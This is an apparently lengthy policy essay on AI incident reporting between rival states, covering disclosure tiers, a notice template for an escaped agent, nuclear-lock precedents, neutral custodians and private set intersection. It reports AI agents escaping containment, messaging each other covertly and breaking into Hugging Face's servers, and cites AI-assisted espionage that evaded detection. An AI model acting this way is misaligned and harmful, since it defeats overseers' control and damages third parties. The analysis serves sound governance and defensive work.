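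No law or penalty enforces these labels. Teams respect them mainly because they want to keep receiving warnings, and a team that leaks an AMBER message soon stops getting them. This works reasonably well among teams that exchange warnings every week, but it is less reassuring between two rivals that exchange a few notices a year, because B might decide that one revealing log is worth losing the next notice.

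The labels also restrict only who may receive a message. An analyst in B could obey RED by telling nobody, and still learn how powerful A's agent is. Under AMBER, it is also unclear what counts as the recipient's organisation when the recipient is a government. If it is the whole state, it includes B's intelligence service. A should therefore name the offices that may read each tier, and write every tier on the assumption that B's intelligence service will see it anyway.

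The labels do more to limit information hazards, because neither government wants criminals to learn how the agent got in. B therefore has its own reason to respect them.

### The notice for the escaped agent

Here is how A might fill in a template for the scenario. The numbers of organisations and the deadlines are invented. The first column of content goes to all states and is labelled CLEAR. The second goes only to a named office in B's government and is labelled AMBER+STRICT. The third goes to B's technical responders and is labelled AMBER because they have to pass it on to the hospitals.

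| Field | All states | B's government also receives | B's technical responders also receive | Withheld, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent that a company in A was testing has entered computers in several countries without permission. | It has entered at least eleven organisations in B, including three hospitals. | A list of the affected machines in B. | The worldwide total and the victims elsewhere. Together they would measure the agent's capability. |
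| When | The activity began within the past three days. | The date of the first known entry in B. | The period to search on each listed machine. | When the company noticed. This shows its security posture, and A can release it after the company has improved its monitoring. |
| Is it over? | The company has stopped every copy it has found. Others may be running. | Whether any copies may be running in B. | Which machines to isolate first. | How the company finds and stops copies. A thief could use this to avoid detection. |
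| The system | An AI agent that can act without a person approving each step. | Nothing more. | Nothing more. | The model's name, design and test results. They expose capability and do not help a hospital. |
| Intent | A's government did not order this. An investigation is under way. | No one instructed the agent to enter systems in B. A will send a fuller account within thirty days. | Nothing more. | The agent's instructions and logs. They are the best proof, but they expose capability and security posture together. |
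| Traces | National response teams can request these from the contact below. | Nothing more. | Network addresses and file fingerprints. | The agent's sequence of steps and the flaws it used, at least until the software's makers have fixed them. Someone could repeat the attack. |
| Contact | A telephone number that someone answers day and night. The next update is in twelve hours. | A named official. | A named engineer and an interpreter. | Nothing. |

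A should include the sentence about instructions only if somebody has checked that it is true, because B will remember a false assurance for years.

The second and third tiers should go out at the same time to different people, because the agent moves too fast for the traces to pass through a foreign ministry first.

An undated two-page proposal, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, has similar aims but a different design. Its notice would be voluntary and confidential, and would contain a model card (a developer's description of a model, often with test results), the nature of the failure, containment status, a summary of the impact and follow-up measures. A would lose nothing by attaching the model card for a model already on sale, but attaching one for an unreleased model would give B much of the information withheld in the table.

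The same proposal allows 48 hours for a report. If that period starts when the incident does, A has twelve hours left after the company notices. If it starts when the company notices, the hospitals could wait three and a half days.

### Too vague to act on

The all-states notice is of little use to a hospital in a third country, whose administrator learns only that an incident has happened somewhere and probably does nothing. A's list of victims is also bound to be incomplete, because the company doesn't know where every copy went. Hospitals in B that are missing from the list therefore have the same problem.

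A could reduce this by giving the traces to any national response team that asks, which is why this option is in the table. But if sixty countries ask, A has in effect published the traces slowly. That may be acceptable for network addresses, but it would not be for the agent's sequence of steps.

A fair minimum standard is that an official who reads a notice should know whom to alert immediately. The message to B's government meets this standard, but the message to everyone else does so only for countries with a response team ready to call A.

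### Questions that may be probes

B's officials will have follow-up questions, and A will not always know why they are asking. A responder or an intelligence analyst might have good reason to ask, "How did the agent choose its targets?" Refusing to answer can also reveal information. If A denies three possibilities and declines to discuss a fourth, B will conclude that the fourth is true.

The two governments could agree in advance on a list of permitted follow-up questions, each with a stated defensive purpose, and answer any other question with the same standard refusal. A could also ask B to identify the affected machine that prompted each question. This would take little effort if B were responding to a real incident, although B might not want to admit which of its networks the agent had reached.

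Pustozerova and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that someone might attack a system whose owner has a duty to report incidents, purely to make the owner disclose secrets in the report. A rival state could do this by interfering with an AI company and then waiting for the notice. A voluntary channel offers some protection because A can decline to answer, but if a government declines often, everyone will soon stop relying on the channel.

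### When the government does not know

This assumes that A's government has the facts. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in both countries do not currently provide the information a channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, although some states have passed such laws and bills are stalled in Congress. The White House accord on superintelligence commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to tell regulators and sets no deadlines. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which would supply the expertise in the IAPS plan, has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's equivalent.

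China has more power over its companies, but according to Lee and Hedlin, the CAC shares oversight with several ministries and commissions, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the most experienced experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's logs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without capable agencies, an endorsement from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

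Companies also differ in how much they disclose voluntarily. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks. This measures only what companies publish, and a Chinese company may tell its regulator things it would never make public.

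Where reporting duties exist, they often apply too late. Gomez and colleagues read the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as requiring a report only after actual harm in most cases. On that reading, the company in the scenario might not have to report to anyone until a patient was harmed, unless the agent had also deceived its developer to get around controls. They add that developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to mention it.

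Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is weak in both countries but argue that governments should start on the channel anyway, because waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long. This seems right, since drafting a template takes very little work. But once an official channel exists, B will expect a notice about anything serious, and may read silence as concealment when A's government has not heard from its own company.

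The obvious remedy is the domestic reporting duty that Triolo thinks each government needs. Companies would have to report a loss of control within hours to the office that runs the channel. They will resist if they expect punishment or leaks. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where the law requires reporting but also removes identifying details and protects the people who report from punishment. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked trusted systems for sharing incidents second in importance among measures to secure AI.

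## The case for sharing protective measures and withholding the mechanism

A hospital can block a network address without knowing which AI agent used it, and install a patch without knowing how anyone found the flaw. A could therefore send B only protective measures and keep the explanation to itself. Tiered disclosure delays the explanation, but under this approach A may never send it.

A's security officials would like this approach because a protective measure usually doesn't show how capable the agent is. A patch is the same whether the agent found the flaw in nine minutes or nine weeks. B's responders might like it too, because they can test a patch themselves but would have to take much of A's account on trust.

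### Seven kinds of measure

In the table below, a fingerprint is a short code, computed from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. The times in the last column are rough estimates.

| Measure | What B can do with it | What it reveals | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Search its logs for past break-ins and block the addresses | Little that B's own logs don't already show | Hours or days, if the agent moves to new servers or rewrites its files |
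| Detection rules for suspicious behaviour | Catch break-ins that use new addresses and files | Part of the agent's method, and what A's company is able to notice | Weeks or months, until the behaviour changes |
| Patches | Close the flaw | The flaw itself, to anyone who compares the old and new versions of the software | Never for that flaw, but the agent may find another |
| Lists of revoked passwords and access keys | Lock out whoever is using them | Which organisations lost them | As soon as the intruder creates new ones |
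| Fingerprints of stolen model files | Recognise an exact copy on a server in B | That somebody stole a model from A's company | As soon as somebody alters the file |
| Screening rules | Refuse dangerous requests, such as certain orders for synthetic DNA | What A considers dangerous and, by omission, what would get through | Years for a list of dangerous materials, much less for the wording of requests to a chatbot |
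| Tests for a known failure | Check whether its own AI systems fail in the same way | The failure, and perhaps how to provoke it | When newer models fail differently |

The protective measures that reveal the least also tend to stop working soonest. Blocking a network address the agent uses reveals almost nothing about it, but the agent can abandon that address within the hour. A rule for detecting the agent's behaviour lasts longer because it describes how the agent works, which is what A wanted to withhold.

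AI has probably made simple protective measures become outdated faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if any did, rebuilt it until none did. Anthropic, whose Claude models the group was using, concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, evade new detections faster than defenders can write them. An escaped agent might not try to hide, but A can't count on that. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic said that detections would have to evolve as fast as the attacks, and that it had extended its own to cover high-risk behaviour.

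Revoking credentials has a similar problem. The 2026 threat report describes criminals who created new credentials inside their victims' systems to keep their access after a reset. But in one case attackers used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, and a list of revoked keys shared in the first few days would have stopped them sooner. Speed matters, since another intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

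Fingerprints of stolen models are awkward to send to a rival. If B's intelligence service took the model, it mainly learns from the fingerprint that A has noticed the theft.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating without the right codes. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Citing work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the paper gives two reasons why this was possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The United States stood to gain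 from better Soviet locks because an unauthorised Soviet missile would probably have been heading for it or one of its allies.

Pakistan got less, although it was a US partner at the time. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that the US government debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to offer the locks because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. State Department officials ruled that the transfer would be illegal, and others feared that it would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The same fear had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing the locks with China in the early 1990s.

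The United States instead spent almost $100 million over six years on a classified programme to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), which summarises the same New York Times report. Officials disagreed about how well this had worked, partly because Pakistan would not reveal critical details of its arsenal. Pakistan's Foreign Office rejected the story, saying in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) that Pakistan was learning from other countries' best practices and that its "red lines" on such cooperation had always been clear.

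The United States told its main enemy more about the locks than it later told a partner. Part of the reason is probably legal, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the State Department officials cited, did not exist in the early 1960s. The technology also mattered, because a government can describe a simple lock in a few pages, but a lock built deep into a weapon is hard to explain without describing the weapon. AI safeguards may also be getting harder to separate from the systems they protect. Bucknall and colleagues point out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common safety technique, also makes the model perform better, so a government that shared the technique would be sharing capability as well.

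Pakistan suspected that American-made locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable its weapons. B would have the same worry about any program A asked it to run on hospital servers. A should therefore send rules that B's engineers can read and implement themselves, much as Soviet engineers could have built their own locks from a basic design. A patch should come from the software's maker through the usual update.

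This precedent is limited because nobody needed the lock designs within hours, as B may need protective measures during an AI incident. The locks also restrained the recipient's own weapons, whereas most of the measures in the table would protect B from A's agent. The measure most like the locks is a test for a known failure. If A's agent escaped because of a fault that other companies' agents may share, A benefits when B finds the fault in its own agents before one of them escapes into A.

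A complicated measure also needs specialists on both sides who can discuss it, and the two governments have few such contacts even in the nuclear field. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, says strategic competition has derailed official US–China engagement on nuclear security. NTI helped non-government experts keep talking, and they met in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that the two countries opened together ten years earlier.

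### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues look for areas of technical AI safety in which rivals could cooperate at an acceptable risk. For each area, they ask whether the work would advance AI capabilities in general and whether it would help the rival more than it helps everyone else. They also ask whether it would expose other sensitive information, such as the weak points of a country's power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

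| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about an AI system | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software tools | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
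| Evaluations: methods for testing what a system can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are rated the least risky because writing a standard mostly means codifying what all sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues place AI incident standards in this group, including a common definition of an incident and rules about which details should go to whom. This is encouraging for anyone who wants the United States and China to agree on a template. But the low risk rating assumes that negotiators can avoid sensitive subjects, and A cannot choose the subject after an accident.

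Tests for a known failure should be treated as evaluations, which are riskier to share. A good test of a dangerous ability often includes techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which the recipient can use to improve its own models. For example, researchers found that telling language models to think step by step made them much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test with a numerical score also lets anyone trying to build a dangerous system track their progress.

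According to Bucknall and colleagues, evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model does not seem to carry the same risks. If they are right, A should prefer to send B a test of whether a company's monitoring would catch an escaping agent, and withhold a test of how well an agent can break into a hospital.

The paper's ratings are judgements, and it doesn't try to weigh the risks of each kind of cooperation against the benefits. The ratings were also made with research in mind that two countries plan together over months or years, so they are more useful for deciding what the two governments should prepare now than what A should send on the night.

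### An account without indicators

In November 2025, Anthropic did nearly the opposite of what this approach recommends. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described at some length how an espionage operation using Claude had worked. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and believed the Chinese state was sponsoring it. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, the campaign took place in September 2025 and had about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic said it was sharing the case to help others strengthen their defences.

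Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained nothing they could use. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it had no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and detectable with existing tools, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint. The security blog mbgsec (2025) went further, arguing that Anthropic had published no hard technical data for defenders but had given any capable hacker a blueprint of the attackers' approach.

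Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, did not dispute that the public report lacked indicators. He told CyberScoop that the company had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and that it did not want to give them to the general public. So the critics were right about the report, but by his account some defenders received more than it contained. Outsiders can't judge how useful the private indicators were. A hospital without an agreement had only the public report, and a rival state would presumably have been in the same position.

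Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the GTG-1002 group's way of operating had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This makes mbgsec's complaint more troubling, but it doesn't show that attackers learned from the blueprint in the report. Anthropic notes that publicly available attack software now reproduces much of the method, and if Beaumont was right about the techniques, skilled attackers had little to learn from the report.

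The dispute also led to an argument against withholding the mechanism. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted a fuller explanation, including where the model had failed and how often humans had to step in. She wrote that defenders would find it harder to anticipate what comes next without these details. An explanation may help a hospital against a different attack next year, while indicators help against the one that has just happened.

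Leaving out the indicators also lost Anthropic some credibility. In an article in the AI Incident Database, one critic inferred from their absence that existing detections would have caught the attack and that Anthropic did not want anyone to point this out. According to the article, Anthropic also did not answer requests for technical information from BleepingComputer, a security news site. Outsiders can use indicators to check part of a sender's account, so withholding them invites this kind of suspicion. A therefore has a reason to send indicators even when they have little defensive value left.

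Anthropic seems to have changed its practice. Its September 2026 report lists indicators for several cases, including network addresses that attackers used.

### When there is no patch

The main objection to this approach is that some AI failures have no protective measure to share. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models remained vulnerable to prompts written to get around their safeguards, and that current safety methods offered limited guarantees, especially for agents and new kinds of failure.

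The best reply is that B only has to keep A's agent out of its hospitals, not repair it, and can do this with ordinary measures such as patching the software the agent attacked and changing stolen passwords. However, Gekker and colleagues warn that cost, distribution and a lack of capacity can delay a fix or prevent organisations from adopting it. A would also have to keep sending new measures while copies of the agent were running, because the agent might change what it does.

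This reply works less well for harms that do not pass through a computer network. If a model is unusually good at persuading people to hand over money, or at helping somebody design a pathogen, A may have nothing to send except a warning that the model can do it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for such warnings inside the United States. Developers and researchers would report a dangerous capability to a government coordinator, which would alert the agencies and companies that could prepare defences before the public heard about it. The proposal makes sense within one country, but between rivals the warning itself exposes the capability, so A has to decide whether sending it is worth that exposure.

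The other part of the objection is that a defence can reveal the weakness it covers. A test that reproduces a failure exactly is close to a set of instructions for causing it, and a screening list of dangerous DNA sequences is useful to somebody looking for one. To reduce this exposure, A can make the measure less specific. For instance, A could send B a general test that puts an agent in a sealed network and records whether it tries to leave, instead of the exact task that led A's own agent to escape. For DNA, A could send fingerprints of the sequences, so that B's suppliers can check orders without reading the list. Both changes make the measure less effective. With fingerprints, for example, a small change to a sequence would get past an exact match.

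B also can't judge intent from protective measures alone. A long list of precise detection rules with no explanation could make matters worse, because B might wonder how A knew so much about the attack. A would therefore have to include at least a short factual notice of whose agent it is and whether anyone has stopped it.

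## The case for a neutral custodian

A's best evidence of an accident is the agent's instructions and logs, which it could show to a neutral custodian instead of to B. B might then learn, without seeing any of the logs, that three examiners had read everything and found no instruction to enter systems in B.

### Secrets that states give to institutions

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson ask why governments that know about breaches of international rules often keep quiet. One reason is that others change their behaviour once they see what a government knows. Carnegie and Carson call this an "adaptation cost". After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Serbian leaders were able to go back and destroy the evidence. A government weighs this cost against the "incrimination benefit" of exposing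 a rival or clearing its own name. A government that expects both faces a "disclosure dilemma" and usually says nothing.

Rival states can share incident information through an international body that can keep secrets. The body receives the sensitive material, its experts check it, and it publishes a conclusion without the details. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did roughly this. American officials had fought with it over classified evidence, but after it adopted procedures to protect such evidence, they gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević.

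Arrangements like this are common. Carnegie and Carson report that almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information. The book's data cover 106 organisations, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a short review in *Ethics & International Affairs*. Carnegie and Carson's most relevant evidence is in their earlier article on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) combined new data on intelligence that states had given the agency with a study of every known case of nuclear proliferation. It found that stronger protection led states to share more intelligence, and that fewer suspected nuclear facilities followed.

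I put more weight on the first finding than the second. The IAEA began accepting intelligence in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, and Carnegie and Carson think the end of the Cold War made the reform politically possible. The same events probably made governments keener to stop proliferation by other means, so it is hard to say how much better secrecy contributed to the fall in suspected facilities.

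A larger difficulty in applying the theory to AI incidents is that an incident notice is mostly about the sender's own failure. The theory predicts that governments will hand over secrets about their rivals and withhold those that incriminate themselves or their friends. This seems to have happened at the IAEA. The United States gives the agency more intelligence than anyone else, and according to Ethics & International Affairs, the agency has therefore scrutinized Iran more and American allies such as Pakistan less. On this theory, A has little reason to tell a custodian how slowly its company noticed what its own agent was doing.

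A does have a reason to prove that it meant no harm. Canada was in a similar position in 1998, when Brazil accused it of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry. Carnegie and Carson say the Canadian government withheld much of the information that could have helped to clear it, which made it look guiltier. They also report that governments shared companies' secrets more often in trade disputes after the World Trade Organization improved its confidentiality rules. A custodian should therefore be most useful for B's question about intent, where A wants B to believe the answer but cannot risk showing its evidence.

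### How existing custodians handle secrets

The IAEA originally checked what governments declared about their own nuclear material. Once it accepted intelligence from members about each other, it could also ask about things they had not declared. In a closed session in February 1993, it showed its governing board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. It then demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

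Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that this kind of sharing creates risks for both the inspectors and the intelligence services, but that verification needs it. One risk is that the accused state never gets to answer the evidence. In the late 2000s, Iran claimed that documents about its suspected weapons research were forgeries, and the IAEA repeatedly asked the governments that had supplied them to let it show Iran more of them. B could likewise be unable to check evidence in A's favor if a custodian reported that A's logs were reassuring but would not let B's engineers see why.

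Secrecy can also extend to information that doesn't need it. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had been changing the IAEA's whole inspection system for a decade without explaining the changes to member states. He was writing after the Associated Press published an Iranian document containing calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. Hibbs thought the document proved little, because outsiders knew too little about it. A leak from a custodian could do A the same kind of damage, since one alarming page of an agent's log would reach far more people than the explanation.

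The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex has the most detailed written rules. A state can mark anything it supplies as confidential, and the head of the organisation that runs the convention can do the same if a leak might cause damage. Staff see confidential material only if they need it for their work. The organisation must notify a state at least thirty days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave.

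If somebody breaches these rules, the head of the organisation must investigate. He or she can discipline the employee and, in a serious case, waive the employee's immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. A special commission handles disputes involving both a state and the organisation. An AI company would probably find the liability rule hard to accept, because its logs might be worth billions of dollars to a competitor and disciplining the employee would not undo the leak.

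The International Committee of the Red Cross has the longest experience of dealing confidentially with governments at war. Its delegates visit prisoners and report what they find only to the authority holding them, not to the other side. It criticises a government publicly only when violations are serious and repeated, private approaches have failed, and publicity would help the victims. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that it could not make a former Red Cross employee testify about what he had seen. Governments let the delegates in partly because of this confidentiality, so the visits are a poor model for passing information between rival states.

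The Red Cross's work with prisoners of war is closer to what B needs. Under the Geneva Conventions, warring states report the names of the prisoners they hold, and its Central Tracing Agency passes the names to the prisoners' own countries. The agency can do this between enemies because the states agreed in peacetime exactly which facts it would relay. A and B could agree on a similar list of facts for AI incidents, which might include whether the agent is still running and whether anyone instructed it to enter B.

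### The Swiss company that two intelligence services owned

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted it because it was Swiss. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two services rigged many of its machines to read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

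Most of the company's staff had no idea. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He could not have confessed, because nobody had told him what he was selling. A custodian's staff might likewise sincerely assure B that the logs were safe and be wrong. The Swiss state was no safeguard either. A parliamentary inquiry found later in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the firm.

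The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they correctly suspected the company of having ties to the West. A US–China custodian would most need to convince governments that are similarly distrustful. Beijing would probably want to inspect the custodian's computers, ownership and staff itself, and is unlikely to accept less after the 2020 revelations about Crypto AG. Washington would surely ask for the same if the host had close ties to China.

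Crypto AG was a private company whose customers could not look inside the machines, whereas the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation answer to boards of governments that watch each other. Supporters of a custodian can fairly cite this difference, but boards of governments did not stop the CIA from using inspection teams in Iraq.

### Custodians for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the most detailed confidentiality rules proposed for an AI body. The treaty, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would ban the training of the most powerful AI systems. Its "Coalition Technical Body" would have to hold the same sorts of secrets as a custodian of incident notices, though the treaty is not designed for such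 notices.

Governments would report medium-sized training runs to this body in advance, including all the code and data. Its staff could read the data only under supervision, with logged access and protections against copying. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site. If they visited a suspected secret facility, they could pass on only what was relevant to the treaty. The division that collects intelligence from governments would have to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. Scher and colleagues compare this duty with the IAEA's and add that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

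However, a later paragraph requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues think both governments would insist on checking compliance for themselves. They may well be right, but the requirement means the body would keep American secrets from almost everyone except China. It is also hard to see how the body could hide the name of a Chinese whistleblower, as the treaty requires, while passing all its information to Beijing. Adapting the treaty for an incident custodian would mean removing this paragraph.

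Nobody seems to have proposed a neutral host state that both the United States and China would accept to hold AI incident information. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but its stated purpose was cooperation on development and governance, and the United States is very unlikely to deposit an American company's logs with an organization headquartered in Shanghai. The IAPS plans for a US–China channel have the two governments talk to each other directly.

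### Comparing lists without a custodian

A and B could do one of the custodian's jobs themselves, using a cryptographic method called private set intersection. Suppose A has a list of the network addresses from which the agent operated, and B has a list of the addresses that recently connected to its hospitals. B needs to know which addresses are on both lists. But A does not want to share its full list, which would show how far the agent spread, and B does not want A to see its hospitals' traffic. Private set intersection would let them find the shared addresses without revealing the others.

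Exchanging hashes of the IP addresses would not keep the addresses secret. IPv4, the older and still common format, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so either side could hash every one and match the results against the hashes it received.

In one well-known method, each side also disguises its entries with a secret number. A and B first use a public rule to turn each address into a number, x. A raises its numbers to the power of its secret, a, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number. B does the same with its own secret, b. They then swap lists, apply their secrets to each other's disguised numbers, and return the results in the original order. An address on both lists ends up as the same number, because

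(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ

Here is an example with three addresses on each side. The prime number is 101, A's secret is 3 and B's secret is 7.

| Whose list | Starting number | After the owner's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| A | 12 | 11 | **29** |
| A | 40 | 67 | 26 |
| B | 12 | 38 | **29** |
| B | 33 | 96 | 77 |
| B | 50 | 86 | 59 |

For instance, 12 × 12 × 12 is 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 11 when A divides it by 101. Only 29 appears twice in the last column, so both sides learn that they share the address behind the number 12. B can now find the hospital that this address connected to. A has also seen 38, 96 and 86, but cannot work back to B's other two addresses without B's secret. With numbers this small, A could try every possible secret, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a different kind of arithmetic that is equally hard to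 reverse.

The method shows each side how long the other's list is, though A could hide its list's true length by adding meaningless entries. More seriously, the method cannot verify the entries. A could leave out addresses that would embarrass it. B could add the addresses its own spies use, to find out whether A had noticed them. The method also doesn't show what happened at a matching address. B would learn that the agent had connected to a hospital, but not whether it had copied patients' records or disconnected after a few seconds.

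A human examiner could investigate both problems, especially if B also gave the custodian its server logs. The custodian could then check whether A's account of the break-ins matched the traces in those logs, without either government showing its records to the other. A could publish a cryptographic commitment to its own logs on the first day, so that it could not edit them undetected before the examiner arrived.

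### Speed, staff, spies and money

A custodian is too slow for the first warning. The draft treaty's deadlines, which Scher and colleagues themselves call aggressive, give a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. The escaped agent spreads within hours, so A would still have to send the addresses of the affected machines directly to B. The custodian could supply the fuller account that A promised to provide within thirty days. B's leaders might have to decide how to respond long before then, but they may find it easier to wait if they know somebody outside A already has the logs.

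An AI custodian would have difficulty finding staff. Carnegie and Carson argue that an organisation needs only modest resources to protect and check secrets, since most international bodies began as groups of technical experts. But an AI custodian would have to recruit its experts from scratch, and many of the people who can interpret an agent's logs work for AI companies or sell services to them. For example, *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for leading developers and governments, and that the paper's recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Gekker and colleagues handled this properly, with a full disclosure and independent reviewers, but B would still want to know who else was paying A's examiners.

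Infiltration is probably the most serious objection to a neutral custodian. An official at one international organisation admitted to Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still think the systems are worth having because they keep out nearly everyone else. That is reasonable for a body with 150 members, but a custodian between the United States and China has to keep each one's secrets from the other, and both are among the few states that could break in.

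Intruders have targeted existing custodians too. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from a car parked nearby. In January 2022 the Red Cross discovered that intruders had spent about seventy days in servers holding data on more than 515,000 people.

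The custodian's best defence is to hold as little as possible. Under the draft treaty's rule against removing data, examiners would read A's logs at the company's site and leave with only their conclusions. A hacker who later broke into the custodian's systems would get only a few pages of conclusions. The rule would not stop an examiner working for B from remembering the logs and reporting what they contained, so A would want a say in choosing the examiners, and B would want to be sure that A had not chosen only friendly ones.

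Whoever pays the custodian can also put pressure on it. Under the draft treaty, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, fund the technical body, appoint its head and can veto its decisions. An incident custodian could not do its job if members could veto its findings, because A could block any conclusion that embarrassed it. Relying on donations would also be risky. The Red Cross depends on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, and the United States has long been its largest donor.

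It would be safer if both governments paid equal shares several years in advance, so that neither could cut off the money after an unwelcome finding. Each could approve the list of examiners before any incident but have no say over their conclusions. The US government might object even to this, given Kratsios's warning about drifting towards global governance, although a dozen examiners reading logs for two governments would have very little governing power.

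## How much do AI incident reports give away?

Those who defend near-silence about AI incidents and those who defend publication disagree first about how much a report reveals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Over the next six weeks, Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside research organisations all published detailed accounts, which analysts in any rival state can read.

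### The Hugging Face incident by date

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents that should have worked alone began leaving messages for one another on the company's internal systems during training in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

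The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Some of its tasks may be impossible. By 8 July, stuck agents had found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. They took less than thirteen hours to get from running code on one machine to having administrative access in several groups of servers.

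Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, published first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, it told users that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model had taken them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated its own agents. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face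 had also found the name of an OpenAI system in its own investigation.

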